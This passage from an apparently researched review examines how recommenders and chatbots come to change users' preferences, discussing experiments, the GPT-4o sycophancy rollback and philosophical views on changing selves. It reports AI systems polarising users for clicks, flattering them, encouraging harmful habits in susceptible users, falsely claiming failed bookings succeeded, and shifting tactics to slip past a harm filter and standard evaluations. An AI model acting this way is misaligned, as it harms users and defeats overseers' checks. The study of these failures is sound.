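- The situation contains enough information to work out the person's θ.
- Different people's preferences change in the same way under the same conditions.
- Training covers the range of people and situations the system will meet.

The first assumption is fairly plausible for a recommender with a long record of someone's clicks, but much less so when ratings come from an anonymous annotator. Where the assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes ratings from different people in different frames of mind, and the system optimizes for a blend of preferences that perhaps nobody holds. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that RLHF combines different people's preferences much like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking.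 Nobody deliberately chose that rule for RLHF. Carroll and colleagues therefore think their mapping probably makes current methods look better than they are.

Current-preference scoring with a longer horizon has no clear counterpart in the mapping. Carroll and colleagues classify the TI-ignoring algorithm from Everitt and colleagues as initial scoring, although the algorithm and initial scoring differ once the person's preferences change.

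### Learners that were supposed to be short-sighted

Even if an objective rewards an agent for changing people, the agent may not learn to do so in training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it were absent. They show that changing the training method can make a learner respond to a hidden incentive, even when the score stays the same.

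In one of their tests, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step, so it is like using a step to change a user who will be easier to please afterwards. A program that maximizes only its present reward should always defect, and simple one-step learners almost always did.

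The researchers then added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Each learner still adapted only to its present reward, but in large populations many learned to cooperate. Learners that had recently cooperated were earning more when the process compared them, so it copied them.

The same thing can happen without such selection. When the researchers ran Q-learning with zero weight on future rewards, the program still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A program that tends to repeat its moves mostly receives the −½ for defecting twice and the 0 for cooperating twice, so its estimated value for cooperation can be about as high as for defection.

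To see what this could do to users, the researchers built the simulated news recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Its users grow more interested in whatever it shows them, and the recommender is scored on how well it predicts their clicks. In 20 pairs of runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

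Some drift was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulation. The evidence that training rewarded drift is that systems with accuracy above about 60% caused more drift with population-based training than without it. Less accurate systems showed the opposite pattern.

It is less clear that the extra drift was a change of preference. The rule that exposure increases interest comes partly from research on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a false story more believable if they have seen it before. This is a change of belief, but it appears in the simulation as a greater tendency to click. The audience can also change without anyone's preferences changing, because a recommender can improve its predictions by driving away users whose behavior it predicts badly. A designer who monitored only the θ of the remaining users would miss these departures.

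The researchers also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its investment. This reduced cooperation in the simple tests to nearly the level of the one-step learners, but it didn't work well in the recommender.

### A recommender that provokes its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a recommender the explicitly long-term goal of getting as many clicks as possible from 30 political posts. At each step, it chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. As is usual for recommenders of this kind, it observed users' clicks but had no explicit model of their opinions. Its objective is real-time scoring under Carroll and colleagues' mapping.

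There were five types of simulated user. The most left-wing type initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others, while the centrist type preferred the centrist source. When users saw posts from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this on studies which found that seeing a lot of opposing content on social media can harden people's views.

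The recommender can therefore gain clicks by annoying people. For the most left-wing user, showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one initially loses 0.3 clicks on average. With twenty left-wing posts still to come, the recommender gains clicks overall if the right-wing post raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 0.015.

The researchers trained the system with Q-learning and then tested it on 10,000 simulated sessions per user type. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their preferences. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it mostly showed them the centrist posts they already liked. It used the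 same strategy with four types of user that were not included in training.

This is good evidence that training rewarded the change. Poor performance alone would not explain why the recommender showed people posts they ignored, then switched to posts they liked, and did this only with users it could polarise.

The size of the gain is less clear. The researchers compared the system with a simple rule that recommends posts at random for the first ten, then sticks to whichever source has done best. The simple rule got about as many clicks. The researchers see this as a further warning, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a safer one did nearly as well. But the random posts include some from the opposing side, so some of the simple rule's clicks probably also came from polarisation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would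 lose by leaving people's opinions entirely alone.

It also can't show what would change in a real person. The researchers use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and represent them all by the probability of a click. Someone who clicks on more left-wing posts after a run of right-wing ones may have become more left-wing, or may just want to read something they agree with for a while.

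### The same recommendations scored three ways

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to comparing the objectives themselves. Each simulated user's taste is represented by a direction on a circle and starts near 130 degrees. It gradually shifts towards tastes that the user expects the available content to satisfy. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are at certain points on the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from users whose tastes have moved there.

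The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. They then scored the items users chose by three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Scoring by the third set gives a natural-shifts score, with random recommendations in place of inaction.

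They also trained a second version of each recommender with what they call a penalty for shifting preferences. In practice, they added all three scores together with equal weight:

Σ [R(x_t; θ_t) + R(x_t; θ_0) + R(x_t; θ_t under random recommendations)], over all steps t

where x_t is the item the user chose at step t. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated sessions.

| Preferences used for scoring | One-step | Long-run | One-step with penalty | Long-run with penalty |
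|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender without the penalty is a real-time future-preference agent. Of the four recommenders, it scores best by the preferences users have at the time (the first row) and worst by the other two standards. It does this by shifting users' tastes towards one region of the circle. The items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their initial preferences.

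The one-step recommender resembles a current-preference agent with the shortest possible horizon. It shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less far, as a side effect of giving them what they wanted at each step. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

With the penalty, the long-run recommender kept users much closer to where they started. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the real-time score fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which may matter to a company that earns money from engagement. The penalized long-run recommender scored only about 8% lower than the one-step recommender without a penalty, which is closer to what most companies were using at the time.

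No recommender in this experiment maximised the initial-preference score alone, so the second row doesn't show what a pure initial-preference agent would do. None of the experiments described here trains initial-, current- and future-preference agents side by side or compares the three designs in tests on real people.

A real company would also have to estimate its users' preferences, because it only sees what they choose. The researchers trained a neural network to do this on 7,500 simulated histories of recommendations and choices. It predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the exact rules for how those preferences changed. The method required a rough assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but a moderate error in that assumption did little harm.

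The researchers then trained new long-run recommenders entirely on users simulated by this network. Judged by the true preferences, the sum of the three scores was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, so the penalty worked even though the training used only estimates. The network's estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but they put the sum without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A designer who used such estimates to decide whether a system was safe enough to release, and not just which of two systems was safer, could be misled.

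The change in this simulation counts as a preference change because the researchers defined it that way. They also chose conditions that would give a long-run recommender an incentive to manipulate people, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Their θ describes what someone is inclined to choose at the moment, which they say represents long-term preferences poorly. The model would capture Alice's craving for a burger but might miss her commitment to eating better.

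### Chatbots that find the susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied chatbots trained on ratings from their own users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations those users liked most and least.

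The experiment covered four kinds of conversation. The last column below is an interpretation of what had to change in the user for the chatbot to get a better rating.

| Conversation | What the chatbot learned to do | Change in the user |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to give in to a harmful habit | Encourage it | None, since the wish was already there |
| User wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip | A false belief, or perhaps less desire to go |
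| User is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | A choice, and then an experience that affects the next rating |
| User asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view | None |

At first, the researchers let every user reward such behaviour, and most of it appeared within a few rounds. They then divided the users in the first kind of conversation into two groups. Users in the susceptible group had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they gave positive ratings when it encouraged them. The other users were independent and didn't reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to tell the groups apart when the susceptible users' backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible, so it could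 use other cues.

The result is strong evidence about what training on user ratings can reward, but weaker evidence about changing preferences. In the first and last kinds of conversation, the chatbot went along with a wish or opinion the user already had. This is closer to an assistant that orders Alice a burger because she will thank it than to one that makes her stop caring about her health. The booking case is mostly deception. The third kind comes closest to a lasting influence, because the user acts on the advice and then rates the chatbot based on what happened. However, the researchers arranged for the harmful action to go well for the user, which they admit is unrealistic.

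Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They conclude that their training method wasn't good enough at longer horizons. So the experiment doesn't test whether a chatbot would learn to influence someone slowly over months, a behaviour that long-horizon real-time scoring would reward.

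Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers had more success when another language model filtered out conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. In the booking case, though, the chatbot merely switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to steering people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

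Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed most of the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original, as expected given that it behaved normally with users unlike those it had learned to exploit. To find the harmful behaviour, a developer would need to examine conversations with the kinds of user involved in the chatbot's training, which outsiders usually can't do.

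The same training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters. The researchers argue that their simulated users don't have to be typical as long as a small minority of real people would respond the same way. That seems plausible for flattery, and for failed bookings personality hardly matters, since no user can see the error. They also cite an experiment with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made language models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right, though this too is a change in what people believe.

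### A chatbot with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user ratings probably made the shift worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI made several changes at once, including some to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, so the episode can't isolate the effect of the ratings as a controlled experiment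 could.

OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users responded well. Like the new reward, the trial relied on what people thought of the model while using it. If a model gets good ratings by telling people what they want to hear, a test that counts those ratings won't reveal the problem. In the 2022 recommender experiment, the real-time score alone would have been misleading for much the same reason.

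OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on the company's community forum). Considering longer-term effects would help more with flattery that people come to regret than with flattery that they come to want.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so an effect on even 2% of them would reach 10 million people. But Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure for their simulation, and it isn't an estimate of how many real users are susceptible.

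In this episode, a deployed model became more agreeable after a change that rewarded agreement. In its account, OpenAI does not report whether anyone's preferences changed as a result. To find out, the company would have needed to know what users wanted before the update and to ask them again some time after withdrawing it.

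## Which preferences have the better claim when a person changes?

Even if OpenAI had found that the GPT-4o update changed what people wanted, it would not have known which preferences should guide the next model. The results about incentives show that a real-time agent converts Bob and that an initial-preference agent can lock him in, but whether either is a fault depends on which of his preferences deserve weight. Philosophers have mostly asked this question about people choosing for themselves.

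### Wanting something now for later

The philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished what someone wants now for now, what they want now for later, and what they will want later for later. Initial- and current-preference agents rate the future by the second kind, and a real-time agent rates it by the third. Final scoring adds a fourth kind, what the person will want later for earlier times, because it also uses θ_H to rate steps that are already over.

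*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes two men with offers from their pension schemes. Erik can pay an extra £50 this month for a trip to a high-octane theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension payments to effective charities. He thinks this is important, but expects that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

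In both cases, the man's present preference about a later event conflicts with the preference he will have by then. Most people would probably tell Erik to keep his £50, yet many would respect Fernando's wish to bind himself, so neither the present nor the later preference always has the better claim.

One difference between Erik's and Fernando's preferences is whether they are, in Derek Parfit's terms, conditional on their own persistence. Erik presumably wants the trip only if he will still enjoy it, while Fernando wants the money to go to charity even if he stops caring about charity. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers preferences like Fernando's typical of ideals. Someone can want to be honest and healthy in the future even if they will have become dishonest and lazy by then.

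Alice's instruction to refuse unhealthy food looks like an ideal, while her taste for salad is probably conditional. An initial-preference agent that recorded this difference would stop serving salad when she tired of it but would still refuse the burger. But its rating of a salad would then depend on what she wants when she eats it, so the agent could gain by keeping her fond of salad.

### Whether past desires still count

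In a passage Pettigrew quotes, Parfit recalls that when he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he went on wanting it, and asks whether this gives him a reason to write poems now that the desire has gone. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to decide partly by what they wanted ten years ago. The present-aim theory, which Parfit set out, bases rational action on a person's present aims. Carroll and colleagues compare this theory to scoring outcomes by the person's initial preferences, possibly with replanning. With replanning, an agent that scores outcomes this way matches a current-preference agent.

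The main objection to ignoring a person's past preferences is a deathbed case. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has valued facing death without religious comfort. In his last minutes he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call one, a conclusion many people find hard to accept.

Brandt replied that Bill's new desire is not "ideal" and can be ignored. Pettigrew points out that Brandt has already told Bill to ignore his past values. If Bill ignores his new ones too, he has nothing left to guide him, so calling the priest would be as acceptable as not calling.

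Pettigrew defends Brandt's conclusion better, by arguing that Bill's values probably haven't changed and that he is tempted to act against them. Temptation involves inner conflict, which someone whose values had simply switched wouldn't feel when acting on the new ones. If Alice asks for a burger out of temptation, θ hasn't changed and even a current-preference agent should refuse her. But an agent that infers θ from her requests would record a change and order the burger.

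Pettigrew still thinks past values sometimes matter, for example when the present self benefits from a sacrifice an earlier self made. This is enough to reject the claim that past values never count, but it falls well short of justifying initial scoring, which gives them all the weight.

### Judging a life by how it feels to live it

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist imagines someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. He argues that only a person's attitude to a life while leading it counts, so how they would have felt about it if they had never led it is irrelevant. This view supports a future-preference agent, particularly the real-time version.

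His later paper shows what the view costs. Here are someone's attitudes to two possible lives, where zero is neutral:

| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While leading life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While leading life 2 | 8 | 6 |

This person prefers life 1 whichever life they lead, so life 1 seems better for them. But it also seems that a life is good for someone exactly when they favour it while leading it. This person would favour life 2 while leading it, but wouldn't favour life 1 while leading that. The principle therefore implies that life 2 is good for them and life 1 isn't, so life 1 can't be better. Bykvist keeps this principle and rejects the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better.

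The ratings follow the same pattern as those of the person who preferred inaction by 5 points both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues would defer to that person, while Bykvist's view suggests that the changed life was better for them. Both could be right, because a life can be better for someone without an assistant being entitled to impose it.

Pettigrew's example of Deborah is harder for future-preference scoring. If she becomes pregnant now, while she has a virus, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer around the age of forty, but there is no risk if she waits three months. If she does not wait, she will most likely love that child so much that she is glad not to have had any other. Nobody would have manipulated her into that preference, yet it hardly seems a reason not to wait.

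Bykvist can reply that his model counts only attitudes that are rational, self-regarding, autonomous and authentic. Deborah's later gladness may not count because it is largely about her child, and a preference that someone had manipulated Bob into would not count either. An agent applying this test would need to know where a preference came from as well as what it was.

Another reply is to count only what people would want with full information. Carroll and colleagues include such objectives under "privileged" scoring, which rates every outcome by one set of preferences the designer considers correct. Bykvist doubts that full information would produce a single set, because what an informed person wants still depends on their character. For example, someone who thinks marriage is sacred may still want to marry after learning that they will dislike it, while someone who wanted to marry only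 if they would enjoy it may change their mind.

### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × Σ α_{s,i} × U_{s,i}(a, s), over all states s and times i

where U_{s,i} is how the self at time i in state s rates what happens, and α_{s,i} is that self's weight. Within each state, the weights add up to 1. Putting all the weight on the self at deployment gives initial scoring, and putting it all on the present or last self gives current or final scoring. Real-time scoring doesn't fit so neatly, because there each self rates only its own moment, whereas here each rates the whole life.

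The choice of weights matters a great deal for Bob. Over ten steps, constant videos would produce one natural self and nine influenced ones. Natural Bob rates all ten videos at −1,000 in total, and influenced Bob rates them at 1,000. With equal weights, the videos score

0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 1,000 = 800

compared with 100 for doing nothing. So equal weights let the system outvote natural Bob by creating more of the selves that agree with it.

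Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights, since equal weights could leave someone alienated from their own decisions. He finds few strict rules for setting the weights but, following Parfit, suggests giving more to selves that are more closely connected to the present one through shared memories, beliefs or values. Natural Bob shares few relevant values with a conspiracy theorist. As long as his influenced selves together get less than 55% of the weight, doing nothing scores higher than constant videos.

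This protection lasts only while natural Bob sets the weights. If a friend converts him, his closest connections will be to his influenced selves, and a system that updates the weights will start showing him videos, as a current-preference agent does. Carroll and colleagues make the related objection that reassessing weights at every decision can lead to inconsistent plans. Pettigrew argues that being open to exploitation doesn't make a person irrational, but even if he is right, a designer still has a problem if the system keeps undoing its own work.

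Carroll and colleagues also ask whether the weights count something twice. When natural Bob rates a future of conspiracy videos at −100, he may already have taken into account that he would be happy with them. Pettigrew would separate someone's "local" utilities, which record what they value at one time, from the "global" ones they use to decide. However, a system that learns from Bob's requests has no obvious way to tell which kind it has measured.

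### Choices nobody can rate beforehand

All of these positions assume that the person, or someone helping them, can tell how a later self would rate a life. L. A. Paul doubts that they can when an experience transforms the person. Pettigrew describes spending years wondering whether to adopt a child, and seeing some friends come to value time with a new child above time with their friends. Someone who has never been a parent may be unable to know what value parenthood would have for them.

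If Paul is right, initial scoring works poorly for choices that would transform the person, because θ_0 contains no reliable rating of the new life. She and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for nudges that is closest to final scoring, but an agent using it in advance still has to predict the person's later judgement.

Pettigrew treats the unknown values like any other uncertainty. A prospective parent can assign probabilities to the ways their values might develop, perhaps by looking at other parents, and then calculate as usual. Paul replies that a choice made this way would not be authentically their own. An assistant with data on thousands of parents might well predict Alice's later satisfaction better than she could. Paul's objection would still apply if the assistant used this prediction to decide for Alice, but much less if it shared the prediction and left the choice to her.

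Transformative experiences also complicate the case against adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone when judged from one point in time and unobjectionable when judged from another. On this view, Alice's contentment after her assistant soothes her worries could be bad for her by her earlier standards and fine by her current ones. A designer may not find a verdict that holds regardless of when the question is asked.

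### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

In the formal model, Bob's problem is normatively ambiguous because his two sets of preferences favour different policies. The general condition covers every θ the person could come to have, with each θ rating every step:

there is no π that maximises E[Σ R(S_t, a_t; θ)] for every reachable θ

The case where both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points is unambiguous. In an ambiguous problem, any objective has to favour some preferences over others.

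Carroll and colleagues use the example of Diana and her AI trainer to argue against expecting a general rule to favour the right preferences. Tired Diana's ratings of nudges and inaction match natural Bob's ratings of videos and inaction, and energised Diana's ratings match influenced Bob's. A rule based only on these ratings therefore cannot favour the initial preferences in one case and the influenced preferences in the other.

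The nudge affects Diana's preferences just as the videos affect Bob's, so a rule based only on this structure must treat the two cases alike. Scoring by initial preferences protects natural Bob but leaves tired Diana on the couch. Real-time scoring, given three or more steps, gets Diana moving but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the trainer should act and the video system shouldn't, every such rule gets one case wrong. *Constructive Alignment* makes a similar point in words, arguing that preference satisfaction can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

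The argument needs both judgements to be firm, but the judgement about Diana is less firm than the other. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her could be paternalistic. They consider leaving her alone more or less acceptable and find the nudge hard to judge. A reader who agrees would see no serious mistake in a rule that recommends inaction in both cases.

Someone could also object that the numbers are wrong, since a real Diana would not mind a nudge as much as Bob minds being converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that methods for learning preferences could plausibly produce the same or very similar ratings in both cases. And unless ratings from different people and times share a scale, a difference in size may mean nothing. Whatever the numbers, each version of the person would still prefer the policy that produced it.

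A stronger reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Bob's videos probably work by giving him false beliefs, while Diana's nudge needn't deceive her. She may also have chosen the trainer and be able to switch it off. If the designer records such facts in the state, the two problems are no longer identical, and a rule can treat them differently.

This reply seems right, and it limits what the result shows. A rule based only on the ratings can't fit both judgements, but one based also on how the change came about might. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, and say that recording everything relevant would be very hard in practice. A designer could write separate rules for Bob and Diana, but a social media system can affect people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and nobody can write a rule for every kind of influence in advance.

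The extra facts also have to be the right ones. Strohmaier and Messerli mention the proposal that preferences should change when the reasons that motivate someone change. If a philosopher stops caring about intellectual work, a new preference for carpentry would make sense, but one for mathematical logic probably wouldn't. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests that when people's preferences aren't yet well formed, a designer should keep presenting them with cases and wait for settled answers. Neither test would be enough in Bob's case, because he could have reasons for his new preferences and hold them steadily.

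### Acting only when every version agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids deciding which changes are legitimate. The agent may follow a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

E[Σ R(S_t, a_t; θ)] under π ≥ the same total under inaction, for every reachable θ

The agent discards a permitted policy if another permitted policy is at least as good according to every version θ of the person's preferences and better according to at least one. The whole rule is called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". It generalises Pettigrew's requirement that people endorse a nudge both before and after it, and it never compares one version's ratings with another's.

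For Bob, consider a policy that shows k videos over H steps. The totals are

natural Bob: 10H − 110k

influenced Bob: −100H + 200k

Influenced Bob gains from every video, but even one video leaves natural Bob with less than the 10H he gets from inaction. A policy that chooses at random does no better, since the same formulas hold with k as the expected number of videos. The only permitted policy is therefore to do nothing. Diana's trainer may never nudge her, by the same calculation.

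The rule does sometimes permit action. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant can persuade Taylor to do either. After taking up either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, so the problem is ambiguous. But the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore lets the assistant encourage either career and forbids doing nothing, but it gives no reason to choose one career over the other.

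The baseline gives some versions of a person an advantage, even though the rule looks neutral between them. Here the baseline is inaction, which is natural Bob's favourite policy and influenced Bob's least favourite. If Bob's feed showed conspiracy videos by default, inaction would leave them there, and influenced Bob could veto their removal.

Every reachable set of preferences also gets a veto, however odd. The more ways a system has to change someone, the more vetoes there can be, so a very persuasive assistant might be allowed to do almost nothing. That may be the right result for manipulation, but it would also stop the assistant from giving ordinary help. Carroll and colleagues say that if no action passes, the designer should ask whether to build the system at all.

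The rule can also be too permissive. By their calculations, it lets Charlie's assistant make him anxious about dehydration. Each version of Charlie would rather drink 2 units than 1, and each has a fixed level of anxiety however much he drinks, so no version counts the extra anxiety as a drawback of being persuaded.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further. They argue that preferences can't be the target for an AI system with a broad range of tasks, because preferences change, depend on context, and are constructed from deeper reasons and values. In their view, such a system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower role to standards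 specific to that role.

This lets a designer distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. A trainer's job includes encouraging reluctant people to exercise, and a client who hires one expects some pushing. Turning viewers into conspiracy theorists is not what a video service is for, even if they would later be grateful. The cases differ in the purpose of each system, so they can differ even when the ratings are identical. People already rely on such standards with one another. Carroll and colleagues observe that we generally manage to help others in acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh their earlier and later selves.

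The proposal gives less guidance within a role. A good assistant might remind Alice of her earlier instruction, ask whether she means to cancel it, and then order the burger. Another might insist on waiting a day, because she asked it to refuse later requests. Both seem defensible, and choosing between them means deciding again how much her earlier preferences should count. Under the proposal, though, Alice and others could settle this openly beforehand, as clients do with a doctor or a financial adviser, instead of leaving it to whichever θ the training data happened to record.

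The formal results also apply to norms. A score for whole courses of events can include a rule such as "never exploit a false belief", provided the score can depend on the history and the designer records the relevant facts. The rule's advantage is that it gives the designer a reason to record those facts.

Norms can also change, and widely used systems can help change them. If millions of people grow used to assistants that soothe them, they may come to think a good assistant should soothe them. The designer would then have to choose among the norms people agreed on at deployment, the ones they hold now, and the ones they are coming to accept because of the assistants.
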